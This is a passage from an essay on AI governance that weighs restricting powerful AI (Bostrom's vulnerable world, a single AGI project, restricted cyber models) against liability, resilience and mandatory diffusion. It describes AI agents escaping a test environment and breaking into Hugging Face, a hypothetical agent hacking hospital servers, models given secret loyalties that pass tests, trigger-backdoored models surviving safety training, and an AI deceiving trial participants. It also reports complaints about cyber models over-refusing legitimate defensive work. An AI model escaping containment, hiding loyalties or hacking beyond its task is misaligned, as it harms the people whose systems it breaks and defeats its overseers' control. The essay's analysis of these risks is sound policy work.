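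The outcome also depends on how the world is organised. Governments today can't reliably stop people from secretly doing things that almost everyone condemns, states can't reliably make one another cooperate, and people's motives vary enormously. Bostrom calls this the semi-anarchic default condition. A world that left this condition through much stronger policing and global governance might survive a black ball.

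Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". An atomic bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to produce, but physicists could not have been sure a bomb would be so hard to make before they understood the reaction. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by running a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. The threat of punishment would not stop everybody. However self-defeating an act may be, he writes, "there is some residual fraction of humans who would choose to take that action" (quoted in the encyclopaedia article *Vulnerable world hypothesis*).

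Simple arithmetic shows why numbers matter. Suppose that each person with access to such a weapon has a one-in-a-million chance of trying to use it in a given year. If N people have access and decide independently, the chance of at least one attempt that year is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)ᴺ

If 200 people have access, the chance of an attempt in a given year is 0.02%. With a million people it is 63%, and with ten million an attempt is practically certain. But if defences stop 99 of every 100 attempts, a million people with access would cause a successful attack in only about 1% of years. Supporters of restriction therefore have to show that defences can't get that good in time.

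Biology comes closest to Bostrom's example. Buterin, who usually argues against central control, wrote in 2023 that someone could already design a genetic sequence and have a laboratory make and ship it within five days. He added that people might never learn who released an artificial plague, which would make deterrence useless. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons. But an attacker with a model's advice would still have to grow and handle the pathogen, and companies that make DNA can refuse suspicious orders.

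The evidence about hacking is firmer. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Without human guidance, it found nearly all of the flaws that Anthropic described in detail. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for strong security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it. But few cyberattacks come close to Bostrom's definition of devastation, and a software maker can fix a flaw for all its users with one update.

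Bostrom imagines a "freedom tag", a wearable device that continuously uploads video and sound for computers to interpret, to show what strong preventive policing might involve. He offers it as a scenario to weigh and recognises that such a system could serve a tyrant. Buterin cites the tag as the extreme form of central control for safety. He would rather make more attacks fail, and he describes an imagined pandemic in 2042 that cheap air testers, filtered air and voluntary masks end within two months.

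### The case against concentration

Buterin fears that robot armies would free rulers from depending on people who might refuse orders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, explains how a small group could use AI to seize control of a country.

One danger of concentrating powerful AI is that a head of state could replace people with AI systems that obey him alone. The change could begin for ordinary reasons, such as saving money or reacting faster in battle. Officials might give little thought to what the machines should do when the leader's orders conflict with the law. An AI soldier will refuse an illegal order only if somebody has built it to.

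A developer's staff could also give a model a secret loyalty, so that it behaved normally in tests but served one person when it had the chance. AI systems increasingly help build their successors, so they could pass the loyalty on until governments and armies depended on models that had it. Experiments already support part of this scenario. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported that a model trained to misbehave in response to a particular trigger could keep doing so after standard safety training.

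The last route is exclusive access. The head of a leading project could set a huge number of copies of its best model to work on strategy, weapons and hacking, while everyone else had weaker models or none. Davidson and colleagues recommend rules, binding on governments too, against helping with coups. They also recommend audits for secret loyalties and sharing the strongest abilities among several independent bodies. These remedies need outsiders with enough skill and access to notice a plot, and a secret project would have few such people.

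No one has staged such a coup, and the argument concerns systems more capable than those of 2025. Bostrom worries about the rare fanatic in a large population, whereas this argument is about the few people who could run a leading AI project. They are not a random sample, since they have sought power and would have both a motive and an opportunity to keep it. The one-in-a-million figure would be much too low for them.

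A coup gets harder as more people gain comparable AI, because its leaders must be stronger than everyone who might resist. Attacking with a pathogen requires no such advantage, so an attack becomes more likely as more people learn how to carry one out. One can therefore favour restricting help with pathogens while opposing any monopoly on general-purpose AI.

### One project for the whole world

The most extreme chokepoint would be a single project with a legal monopoly. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes that only one international body be allowed to develop advanced AI anywhere in the world. Some developers define AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

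Countries that signed the treaty would ban all other training runs above a suggested limit of 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the amount at which the EU now presumes systemic risk. The limit would fall as training methods improved. These countries would order cloud companies to block banned runs, record who owns advanced chips, and withhold chips and chipmaking equipment from countries that stayed out. At the rental price Heim and Koessler used, a run of 10²⁴ operations costs about $700,000, so the ban would now cover many ordinary companies.

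Inside the facility, researchers would start with models about as capable as existing ones and try to prove them safe, moving on to stronger models only if they succeeded. Members would share the results, beginning with scientific discoveries such as new medicines. The computers would not be connected to the internet, and the scientists would accept background checks, monitoring of their private lives and bans on similar work after they left.

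Hausenloy and colleagues admit that they do not address whether governments would ever agree to the ban. Because one laboratory might make slower progress on safety than many, they suggest a network of fewer than ten. They acknowledge that a wide membership would make the project fairer but harder to keep secret. They also warn that methods invented to make small, safe models more capable could leak, and that others could apply them to the largest models.

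Secrecy creates a further problem. The scientists would be best placed to discover that a colleague had given the system a secret loyalty, but they could go to prison for revealing classified information. A second statement of the plan, *Taking control* (2023), promises "democratic oversight" of dangerous AI. But it lets "world leaders and AI experts" decide which innovations are safe, and many world leaders do not answer to voters.

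Buterin objects that MAGIC would become a world government if it succeeded. Its members could threaten to leave or stop paying while it still depended on them, but it is unclear what leverage they would have once it controlled a superintelligent system. Researchers more open to international projects also take this worry seriously. In a discussion of Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), Rose Hadshar considered whether the first developer of AGI could become a de facto world government. She also discussed a model based on Intelsat, the international satellite consortium founded in 1964, which would treat AGI as commercial infrastructure instead of a weapon or a science project. A company with several governments as shareholders would at least have owners who could outvote its managers.

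### One project for the West

Aschenbrenner proposes a national effort by the United States and its allies to build superintelligence before China does. He expects superintelligence to give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons", and trusts the American constitution to restrain whoever controls it. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a similar programme.

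Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares a single project with several competing ones. Its main considerations fall on both sides:

| Issue | Why one project might help | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Racing among Western developers | No Western rivals to beat | Regulation could calm a race among several, and rivals also examine one another's safety claims |
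| Racing with China | Pooled chips could lengthen the American lead | China could pool its own chips or blockade Taiwan, and bureaucracy could slow the work |
| Theft of model weights | Fewer systems to guard, with government security | A bigger prize would attract earlier and stronger attacks |
| Concentration of power | Its founders could add checks and let companies sell access | The project could ignore the checks once it was powerful |

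Forethought concludes that one project would probably be worse overall because of the last row, but stresses that it is very unsure. Competition forces companies to sell their best models, which gives the rest of society some power. A monopoly would share access only as a matter of policy, which is easier to reverse. Two of the writers, Hadshar and Davidson, also wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, so this conclusion is not independent support for that argument.

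The urn is also an argument for a single project. If each project had a 5% chance of building a system that escaped control, there would be a 23% chance that at least one of five independent projects did so. The real difference is probably smaller, because the projects would use similar methods and a discovery by one could warn the others. But the difference would be larger if competition made each project more careless.

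### The Manhattan trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the case for a race to superintelligence fails on its own assumptions. They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and well informed, and then ask what rivals would do.

A decisive advantage from AI would have to defeat other countries' nuclear deterrents. A nuclear-armed rival that saw such an advantage coming would have a strong reason to attack the AI project's data centres first, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons to limit the risk of all-out war. The rival could instead steal the project's work and keep pace, so better security against theft would make an attack more attractive. That security would also mean gathering the work in one place, where a single strike could destroy it.

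The United States could escape this dilemma only if its rivals did not understand what was at stake, if it could hide the project, or if the rivals thought they might win. The racing argument rules out the first condition. Secrecy is unlikely because the project would need vast amounts of power and chips. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the original Manhattan Project as evidence that large secrets can be kept, but Katzke and Futerman point out that it leaked key information to the Soviet Union. If the rivals thought they might win, the race would be close, with no spare time for safety. Chips add another danger, since *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to end in war.

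A state that avoided war would still have to control its AI system and then preserve its own democracy. Katzke and Futerman argue that only a sudden jump in ability would give a decisive advantage, because rivals could match gradual progress. A sudden jump would also leave very little time to develop ways to control the system. If the state did keep control, a handful of people would hold an advantage over their fellow citizens as well as over foreign armies.

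The authors conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does. Their illustrative payoffs, with the United States and China as the players, are:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 10 each | United States 0, China 2 |
| United States races | United States 2, China 0 | 1 each |

Let p be the probability that China holds back. Holding back is then worth 10p to the United States, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better if p is more than one in nine, so the United States needs only a little trust in China. But this threshold depends heavily on the payoff for winning alone, which is 2 here. An American leader who valued a lone victory at 9 would hold back only if p were above one half. If the value were above 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma,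 and racing would always be the better choice for each side. Aschenbrenner thinks victory would protect democracy, so he would presumably choose a high number. Katzke and Futerman's warnings about control and domestic power are reasons to choose a low one.

In another of their examples, American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. They regard the two outcomes as equally bad, so they build it. A treaty with inspections that reduced the chance of China building it to 5% would reverse the decision, even for leaders who cared only about national security.

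The weak point in Katzke and Futerman's argument is inspection. They believe that a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. This is doubtful in 2026, because companies train their most capable general-purpose models in commercial data centres, and satellite images can't show which model a data centre is training. Their argument also allows a country to seek a general lead in technology without racing for superintelligence, and they describe this as the dominant view in American politics.

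### Would many AIs stay many?

One alternative to a single project is a balance among many. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), a blog essay, uses "AI monotheism" for a future in which one AI controls everything and "AI polytheism" for a long period with many AIs of roughly equal power. Buterin prefers many AIs to one, but he doubts that the balance would last.

His doubts come partly from Ethereum, where reducing the dominance of the Prysm program took deliberate effort. Many ordinary markets also drift towards a single dominant supplier. Ethereum's users had years to act, and the program had no means of defending its position. A leading AI company would have investors who wanted it to stay dominant, and a superintelligent AI might defend its own position.

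Recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs better versions of itself, could make the imbalance permanent. Suppose a rival always stays three months behind the leader. If the leader's ability doubles every six months, the rival has about 70% of it. If that ability starts doubling every two weeks, the same three-month lag leaves the rival with about 1%, too little to balance the leader's power.

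The evidence so far fits gradual improvement. Several companies are close to the front, and open models trail the best closed ones by only a few months. But five American companies own most of the chips, so even many competing models could depend on very few owners. Rapid improvement would threaten the balance of power whether or not governments had tried to spread AI. Katzke and Futerman also think a single project would be most dangerous if improvement were rapid. Gradual improvement would make both concentrating AI and spreading it safer.

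Buterin also objects that even if a world of many superintelligent AIs stayed balanced, people might become something like pets, safe and comfortable but no longer in charge. He would prefer AI to develop as a tool that extends human thinking, perhaps eventually through direct links between brains and computers. But he also expects that in any competition, societies that let machines decide will outperform those that insist on human control, so these tools would have to keep up with fully independent AI. Nobody has shown that they can.

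### Hacking models for approved users

The restricted cyber models of 2026 offer a small test of these arguments. Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. Nolan (2026) reported that the company worried Mythos Preview would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. Anthropic gave the model to launch partners including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It also promised up to $100 million in free use.

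In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. For most partners, a major attack on that organisation could affect more than 100 million people, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic selected the partners while in contact with the US government, which had enough influence to get a telecommunications company removed.

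By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. People outside the programme benefited too, because they received the fixes. Anthropic says developers have patched the three flaws it described in detail, which were in OpenBSD, the video software FFmpeg and Linux. For many others it published only a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the details. Once it releases the details, anyone can check them against the hash and confirm that Anthropic knew about the flaw in April.

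Anthropic says the bottleneck is now confirming flaws, reporting them and getting them fixed, rather than finding them. Attackers can still exploit unrepaired flaws, and a list of thousands would be valuable to steal. So the total of 10,000 is a better measure of the model's skill than of how much safer software has become.

OpenAI's Daybreak programme works by application. Individuals and organisations that do authorised security work can apply, and OpenAI checks their identity, monitors their use and makes them sign legal statements. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two levels, Blue for most defenders and Red for advanced research. The company tested how often its models would carry out advanced requests, such as getting around a login or combining several flaws into one attack:

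| Model and level of access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue access made almost no difference for advanced work in this test. It may help a good deal with ordinary work such as reviewing code, which the test did not cover. In one of OpenAI's examples, only GPT-5.6-Cyber agreed to provide a tool that gets past a Mac's password store and decrypts the browser's saved cookies. OpenAI is cautious because a tester might need that tool to show a client how exposed it is, but a thief would ask for it in the same words, and OpenAI can tell them apart only by knowing who is asking.

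Through Daybreak, OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, and Google repaired the main one. OpenAI also reports more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system that could let an intruder gain greater control of a machine.

Defenders outside the programmes complained that safeguards got in their way. Many faced high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), and the researchers who signed the June letter about Fable 5 feared that more restrictions would follow. The companies partly agree. OpenAI admits that its safeguards can block legitimate work. Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the strongest tools, and its 200 or so partners would be at most one in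 500 of them.

Admitted companies also gain a commercial advantage. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports that approved companies such as Cloudflare and Cisco can build OpenAI's cyber abilities into their own products. Two of Anthropic's launch partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, compete in security software with companies that did not get the model in April. Choosing large suppliers is sensible because their repairs reach the most people, but it also lets an AI company give some security firms a head start over others.

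Both companies later changed their terms. In October Anthropic opened three access levels that security teams can apply for, all of which include its newer Mythos 5.1. OpenAI has gradually limited its Blue level to older models. At that level it relaxes the safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, but it generally keeps the standard safeguards on GPT-6 Astra and later models unless the user has Red approval. GPT-6 Cyber requires a further, separate approval. Most defenders approved by OpenAI therefore get full help only from models that are no longer its strongest.

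Anthropic's head start was short, since OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber to approved users four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of the same class within six to twelve months, and thought that some might release them without safeguards. Epoch AI estimates that the best open model trails by six to seven months on cyber tasks, which suggests that an open model would match Mythos Preview sooner, around the end of 2026. But Mythos Preview was unusually strong for its time, so matching it could take longer.

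Concentrating powerful AI in a few companies did not prevent an accident at one of them. In July, OpenAI's agents, running on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The company took days to notice, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*. The best-known AI hacking incident of the year came from a developer with privileged access, which supports Buterin's claim about where danger comes from. It does not show that wider release would have been safer, because thousands of less careful users could also have had accidents. Criminal attacks may also be less well known because criminals had a reason to hide their successes.

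### What the answer depends on

The balance between attack and defence varies by field, so the right answer can too. For software, a short restriction followed by wide release makes sense. Defenders can search their own code for flaws before attackers get the same tool, and fixes are easy to copy. The delay should be long enough for slow but important users, such as hospitals with old equipment, to install the fixes. Protection against a new pathogen takes longer because filters, masks and vaccines have to physically reach people. The case for restricting detailed AI help with pathogens is therefore stronger, and the restriction should last longer.

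A restriction can provide no more time than the holder's lead. Anthropic's lead of perhaps six to twelve months was useful for finding flaws but may be too short for fixing them all. A longer lead would give defenders more time and could let a developer pause before building something dangerous, but it would also extend the period in which the holder has no equal. A lead of a few months among several competing companies gives nobody lasting control, while one secret project with a lead of several years would have much more time for safety, but only if the people in charge chose to use it that way.

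It matters whether anyone can remove whoever holds powerful AI. Customers who dislike Anthropic's choices can turn to OpenAI, and courts and legislatures can overrule both companies. Voters and courts could restrain a national project as long as they remained stronger than it. If the project gained the advantage Aschenbrenner expects, they would lose that power when they most needed it. Checks on such a project therefore have to work before it succeeds, and people outside it have to control something essential to it, such as its chips.

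Open release has a similar problem, since nobody can withdraw a published model if the defences turn out to be too weak. A restricted model that several competing companies offer is easier to correct, because its owners can open it up when repairs are in place or close it again if attackers get in. In 2026 that flexibility depended on a few companies' judgement about whom to trust, and defenders they turned away had no independent body to appeal to.

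## Can liability, defence and openness do the work of gatekeepers?

Export bureaus, licensing offices and AI companies that choose their own approved users all decide in advance who may do something. Most products reach the public without such permission. Nobody needs a licence to make a ladder, but a company whose ladders collapse can expect lawsuits, and building sites have safety nets. Supporters of d/acc want to handle AI in much the same way, by making people pay for the damage they cause, making likely targets harder to damage, and spreading technology widely so that nobody gains lasting power by withholding it.

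### Who should pay?

Liability is a legal duty to compensate people for harm. Buterin would start by making an AI's users liable, because they decide exactly what the AI does. Users who had to pay for damage would want AI that follows their instructions, which is the kind he prefers. He compares it to a mechanical suit for the mind, rather than a new form of life with its own aims.

He also worries that developers who might have to pay for a stranger's misuse would have reason to keep their weights secret, check customers' identities, monitor customers and refuse to serve whole regions. Putting liability close to the point of use gives developers less reason to become gatekeepers.

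The usual objection to making users liable is that many have little money and some are anonymous. Buterin replies that the average customer of an AI developer can afford to pay damages, so developers would still compete to sell products that keep their customers out of court. But only a large company could credibly promise to cover its customers' losses, so user liability might push buyers towards the companies that d/acc supporters already consider too powerful.

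Buterin accepts that somebody with resources must also have a reason to be careful, so he supports some liability for deployers (the companies that offer AI as a service) and for developers. His principle is a "tax" on control. People may build things they don't control, but if they keep control, they must use some of it, perhaps 20%, for purposes that society chooses. A cloud company that can watch and stop an AI agent would have a duty to do so. Someone who published a model's weights and can no longer stop anything would have a much smaller duty.

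A developer can avoid the tax by giving up control. Publishing a model's weights would reduce the developer's legal duties and also make the model impossible to recall. In January 2025 Buterin thought this was manageable because the most powerful models would probably stay closed. They have stayed closed, but by 2026 the best open models trailed them by only about four months.

His least familiar proposal is to hold owners liable if an AI takes over their equipment while doing something catastrophic. If hacking victims had to pay for what attackers did with their machines, everyone who runs a computer network or a biology laboratory would have a reason to secure it.

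### A hacked hospital

A hypothetical case shows how these rules would work together. A small billing company tells an AI agent to find out why a hospital has not paid its invoices. The agent finds an old flaw in the hospital's server that has had a fix available for two months. It breaks in, damages the patient records and uses the hospital's network to get into several others. Surgeons cancel operations, some patients die, and the harm totals $500 million.

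| Party | Role | What it could have done | What it can pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing company | User | Given the agent access only to its own accounts | $2 million |
| Cloud company | Deployer | Stopped the agent from probing other organisations' servers | $48 million |
| First hospital | Owner of hijacked equipment | Installed the fix | $50 million |
| AI company | Developer | Tested the model for break-ins and trained it not to attempt them | $10 billion |

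If only the billing company is liable, the victims recover less than half a cent for every dollar they lost. If the cloud company and the hospital are liable too, the total rises to $100 million, a fifth of the harm. Victims can be fully compensated only if the developer pays and the court lets them collect from whichever defendant has money, which not every American state allows.

The billing company gave an ordinary instruction and could hardly have foreseen the result. The cloud company was better placed to notice the problem, because an agent breaking into a stranger's server behaves differently from one reading invoices, and this supports the tax on control.

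The first hospital could have prevented the attack most cheaply, but making it pay would take money from patient care. It may also have had no fix to install if it relied on an old scanner that the manufacturer no longer supported. A rule that made software suppliers pay for neglecting their products would address that problem better, but Buterin's list doesn't include suppliers.

Suppose the billing company had instead downloaded an open model from a laboratory with $20 million and run it on its own computer. No cloud company would be involved, so the defendants could pay at most $72 million, about 14% of the harm. Nobody would have been in a position to notice the agent and stop it.

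### When the damage exceeds everyone's assets

If the agent had spread to a thousand hospitals and caused $500 billion of harm, even the developer could not have paid for it all. A company worth $10 billion can lose no more than that, however much harm it causes. If the chance of such an attack was one in a thousand, the expected harm was $500 million, but the developer's expected loss was only $10 million. A $50 million safety measure that removed the danger would have been worthwhile for society but not for the company.

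Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has worked out the best-known answer to this problem. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) proposes two changes to American law. One is to apply strict liability, which makes people pay for certain harms however careful they were. Victims now usually have to show negligence, meaning that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, but in a new field a developer can follow every established practice and still release something dangerous. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, activities already subject to strict liability.

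His other change deals with harms too large for anyone to pay for. Courts would award punitive damages, a sum beyond compensation, when an AI causes a small harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe. In his example, an AI running a drug trial deceives people into taking part, and 100 of them each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion. Split among the 100 victims, that gives each $20 million on top of compensation.

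If a jury saw the $500 million hospital attack as a near miss for the $500 billion one, it could add 0.1% of the larger figure, or another $500 million, to the damages. The developer could pay both amounts, and the $50 million safety measure would start to look cheap by comparison.

American courts would resist this. They usually require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. The award in the drug-trial example is 200 times the compensation. Legislators could change the requirement of malice or recklessness, but not the constitutional limit.

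The method also needs enough near misses. Weil calculates that if 1,000 occurred for every catastrophe, punitive damages could cover a catastrophe 1,000 times larger than the defendant can pay for. With only ten near misses, damages against a company worth $10 billion could cover at most $100 billion, a fifth of the harm in the larger hospital attack. Companies might also learn to prevent embarrassing small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil accepted this criticism in the LessWrong discussion *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and replied that courts should give most weight to small harms that are closely linked to the large risk.

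Weil wants liability at the centre of AI governance, while his critics Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see it as a way to fill gaps until regulators act. But Weil would also make developers buy insurance, with coverage that increases with their models' dangerous abilities. A developer that could neither find an affordable policy nor raise enough money to insure itself could not release its model.

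Requiring AI developers to carry liability insurance would make insurers gatekeepers. They would have a better reason to be strict than the auditors in the Gujarat pollution experiment, because a lenient insurer loses its own money. But an insurer can't lose more than it has, so, like the developer, it has only a weak incentive to worry about the largest disasters. If only two or three companies offered cover, their decisions would amount to private licensing.

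### Liability law in 2026

Weil was still presenting his scheme as a proposal in February 2026, according to Harvard College (2026). In California, neither the liability rule in SB 1047 nor the legal protection first proposed in SB 813 became law.

Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. In the hospital case, that would stop the developer, the cloud company and the billing company from simply blaming the agent. They could still argue that they took reasonable care or could not have foreseen the attack.

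The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive is closer to strict liability. It covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product, and makes manufacturers pay for harm from defects without proof of carelessness. Its exemption for free and open-source software supplied outside a business resembles Buterin's tax on control. The directive compensates only individuals, so the patients could claim under it but the hospitals could not. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

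### Resilience instead of non-proliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who argued against licensing in 2023, prefer liability to rules made in advance, but they think it can discourage development and that causes are often hard to prove. They put more weight on resilience, a system's capacity to absorb harm and keep working. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they reject non-proliferation, their term for any policy that limits how many people can obtain powerful AI, including chip export controls, licences and bans on open weights.

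An attacker might use AI to write a persuasive email that tricks an employee into revealing a password. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model can't distinguish this request from a marketing department's, so it must either refuse useful work or help some criminals. In their view, email filters, secure browsers and staff training work better because they act where the attack arrives and also stop phishing emails written without AI. They would similarly counter biological weapons by screening orders for dangerous materials.

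They also argue that non-proliferation creates single points of failure. If safety depends on keeping AI scarce, that protection can disappear at once when a thief leaks a model's weights, a safety technique fails or an adversary trains its own model. They had earlier worried that many products would share the flaws of a few models, which they compare to the 2000s, when worms spread easily because so many computers ran Windows. If only a few companies have the strongest models, only their researchers can study those models closely enough to find faults.

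This is a good argument against relying on scarcity alone. It is weaker against restricting a model temporarily to gain time to repair software, because a leak would end the restriction without undoing the repairs. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor accept that limiting access might help in the short run and that testing models before release could give defenders time. They object to making restriction the main defence: "Nonproliferation is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint."

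Narayanan and Kapoor support their case with the history of tools that find software flaws faster than any person. These tools have been freely available for years, and they ended up helping defenders most, since defenders have fuller access to their own systems. The two admit that teenagers could bring down major online shops in the early days of the internet, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are under-defended now.

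Governments have done little to build resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that a president acting alone can restrict an AI company, whereas resilience requires legislators to provide money, agencies to cooperate and thousands of local organisations to change how they work. They think the United States should get better at this kind of ordinary government. Their case depends more on whether it improves in time, which it may not, than on whether defences work.

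Another weakness is their assumption that AI will remain something like a normal technology. They concede that open models and competition, which they favour, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes several of their premises, including that advanced AI would spread slowly through the economy.

### Adaptation buffers

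Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, takes a position between these two in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She agrees that AI could help terrorists cause a catastrophe and that even one attack could be too many. But she thinks a permanent ban on access would fail, because a dangerous ability gets cheaper to reproduce every year. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch everyone with a large plot of land because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

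She proposes using "adaptation buffers". A buffer begins when people can clearly foresee that AI will soon have a dangerous ability, and it ends when that ability is widely available. During that time, governments and companies should prepare by training the operators of power grids and hospitals, screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment and planning how to recover from a large attack. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, had already called for such adaptation to complement restrictions on what models can do.

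Toner suggests two ways to lengthen a buffer. Developers can delay open release by months or years, which she supports as long as nobody treats the delay as a permanent solution. Researchers can also predict dangerous abilities earlier, for example by testing how much a model helps novices with biology. In 2025 she thought the buffer for creating known pathogens had already begun.

The evidence from 2026 suggests that the buffer for hacking is short. Open models trail closed ones by only six to seven months on cyber tasks, and Anthropic's partners were finding flaws faster than developers could fix them.

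Suppose the buffer is six months and a software maker needs two of them to confirm a flaw and write the fix. Hospitals then have four months to install it. If the number of exposed hospitals halves every two months, a quarter remain exposed when the open model arrives. If it halves every four months, half remain exposed. These rates are assumptions, but they show that slow installation can waste most of a head start, and an attacker needs only one hospital that has not installed the fix.

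Toner acknowledges that someone might find a technique that suddenly makes published models much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. If several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil, she doesn't "particularly like our chances".

### Mandatory diffusion

Buffers depend on slowing the spread of some abilities, but Buterin also wants governments to speed up the spread of technology in general. In his December 2025 essay *Balance of Power*, he argues that big organisations used to lose much of their advantage because they were slow and hard to manage, and because their ideas leaked as employees changed jobs and competitors took products apart. Automation now makes it easier to run a huge organisation with few people, and software lets companies sell products that customers can use but not inspect or change. A firm with twice its rival's resources can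 therefore grow faster, and the gap widens every year.

His solution is to "mandate more diffusion", according to the text quoted by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. He mentions the European Union's rule requiring devices to use USB-C charging sockets, China's requirement that foreign companies share technology, and copyleft licences, which let anyone modify a program if they share the new version on the same terms. He also supports the American ban on non-compete agreements, the contracts that stop employees from joining rivals. A federal court struck down the national ban in 2024 before it took effect, though some states, including California, have their own. Another of his ideas is to tax products according to how proprietary they are, with the tax falling to zero for companies that share their technology.

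Where governments won't act, Buterin recommends adversarial interoperability, the writer Cory Doctorow's term for making products that work with an existing one without its maker's permission. Examples include cheap ink for another company's printer and independent repair shops for tractors. In AI, the nearest equivalent is probably training a smaller model on a leading model's answers. In the same way, an independent engineer could write the missing fix for the hospital's unsupported scanner.

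According to an AI-generated summary, *Vitalik's Balance of Power and Open Stack Essays* (2026), members of the Yak Collective, a discussion group, doubted that the essay's lessons from software apply to physical things. They pointed to railways and chip factories, which need concentrated capital and can't be copied like a program. The same objection applies to AI, because a rival who obtains a developer's methods still needs the chips.

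Mandatory diffusion also needs someone to enforce it. The EU's USB-C rule works because manufacturers need European customers, so the EU is using market access as a chokepoint. Buterin imagines going further and excluding those who refuse to share. A general rule is less open to abuse than a case-by-case permit, but officials would still decide how proprietary each product was.

A more serious difficulty is that diffusion gives defenders less time to prepare before attackers get the same capabilities. If a rule made developers publish their best hacking model, defenders and criminals would get it on the same day. Buterin's proposed solution, d/acc, is to develop openly available defences as fast as new means of attack. Until those defences exist, it would be safer to require developers to share interfaces, security fixes and defensive tools, and to exempt detailed help with pathogens and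 the strongest hacking abilities.

Defences also need money. Buterin acknowledges that technology nobody controls is hard to sell, which means many useful projects would depend on donations or public funds. He has helped design ways for large groups to allocate such funds, but the best-known one became a popularity contest in which obscure but essential software, of the kind hospitals often depend on, got nothing.

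### Where lawsuits and defences stop working

Buterin says liability doesn't solve the problem of dangerous armed forces. Governments generally can't be sued without their consent, a rule called sovereign immunity. Weil adds that even with consent, lawsuits would do little if a state took over the most powerful AI, because officials respond more to politics than to damages. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their essay. Better defences help against armed forces, because a secure hospital network is harder to break into whoever is attacking.

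Liability also works badly for irreversible harm. Compensation can't undo a pandemic, and nobody could sue after human extinction. Punitive damages for near misses are meant to make companies careful beforehand, but they depend on a smaller accident happening first and a court deciding the case in time to prevent a larger one. American lawsuits often take years, and an AI capability can spread in months.

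A misaligned system, one whose goals differ from what its makers intended, is the hardest case. Toner's buffer is the time between an ability's appearance at the frontier and its wider spread. When the dangerous system is itself at the frontier, everyone else has no time to prepare. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, began in a developer's own tests.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same secure infrastructure to protect against misaligned AI, and it should help against systems not much stronger than the defenders' own. They also think AI will help people detect deception by other AI. Toner is less hopeful. She says people have long experience adapting to the misuse of tools but none dealing with machines more capable than themselves, and she does not claim her strategy covers that danger.

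Buterin writes that liability and his proposed pause on industrial chips both have holes and are "only temporary stopgaps". Liability encourages people to build better defences, but it can't stop a dangerous training run that is already under way. Someone who accepts his estimate of the danger therefore still needs a way to slow AI down in an emergency, and for that he proposes a control that would apply to every industrial chip.

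## Can a chokepoint be built that nobody can misuse?

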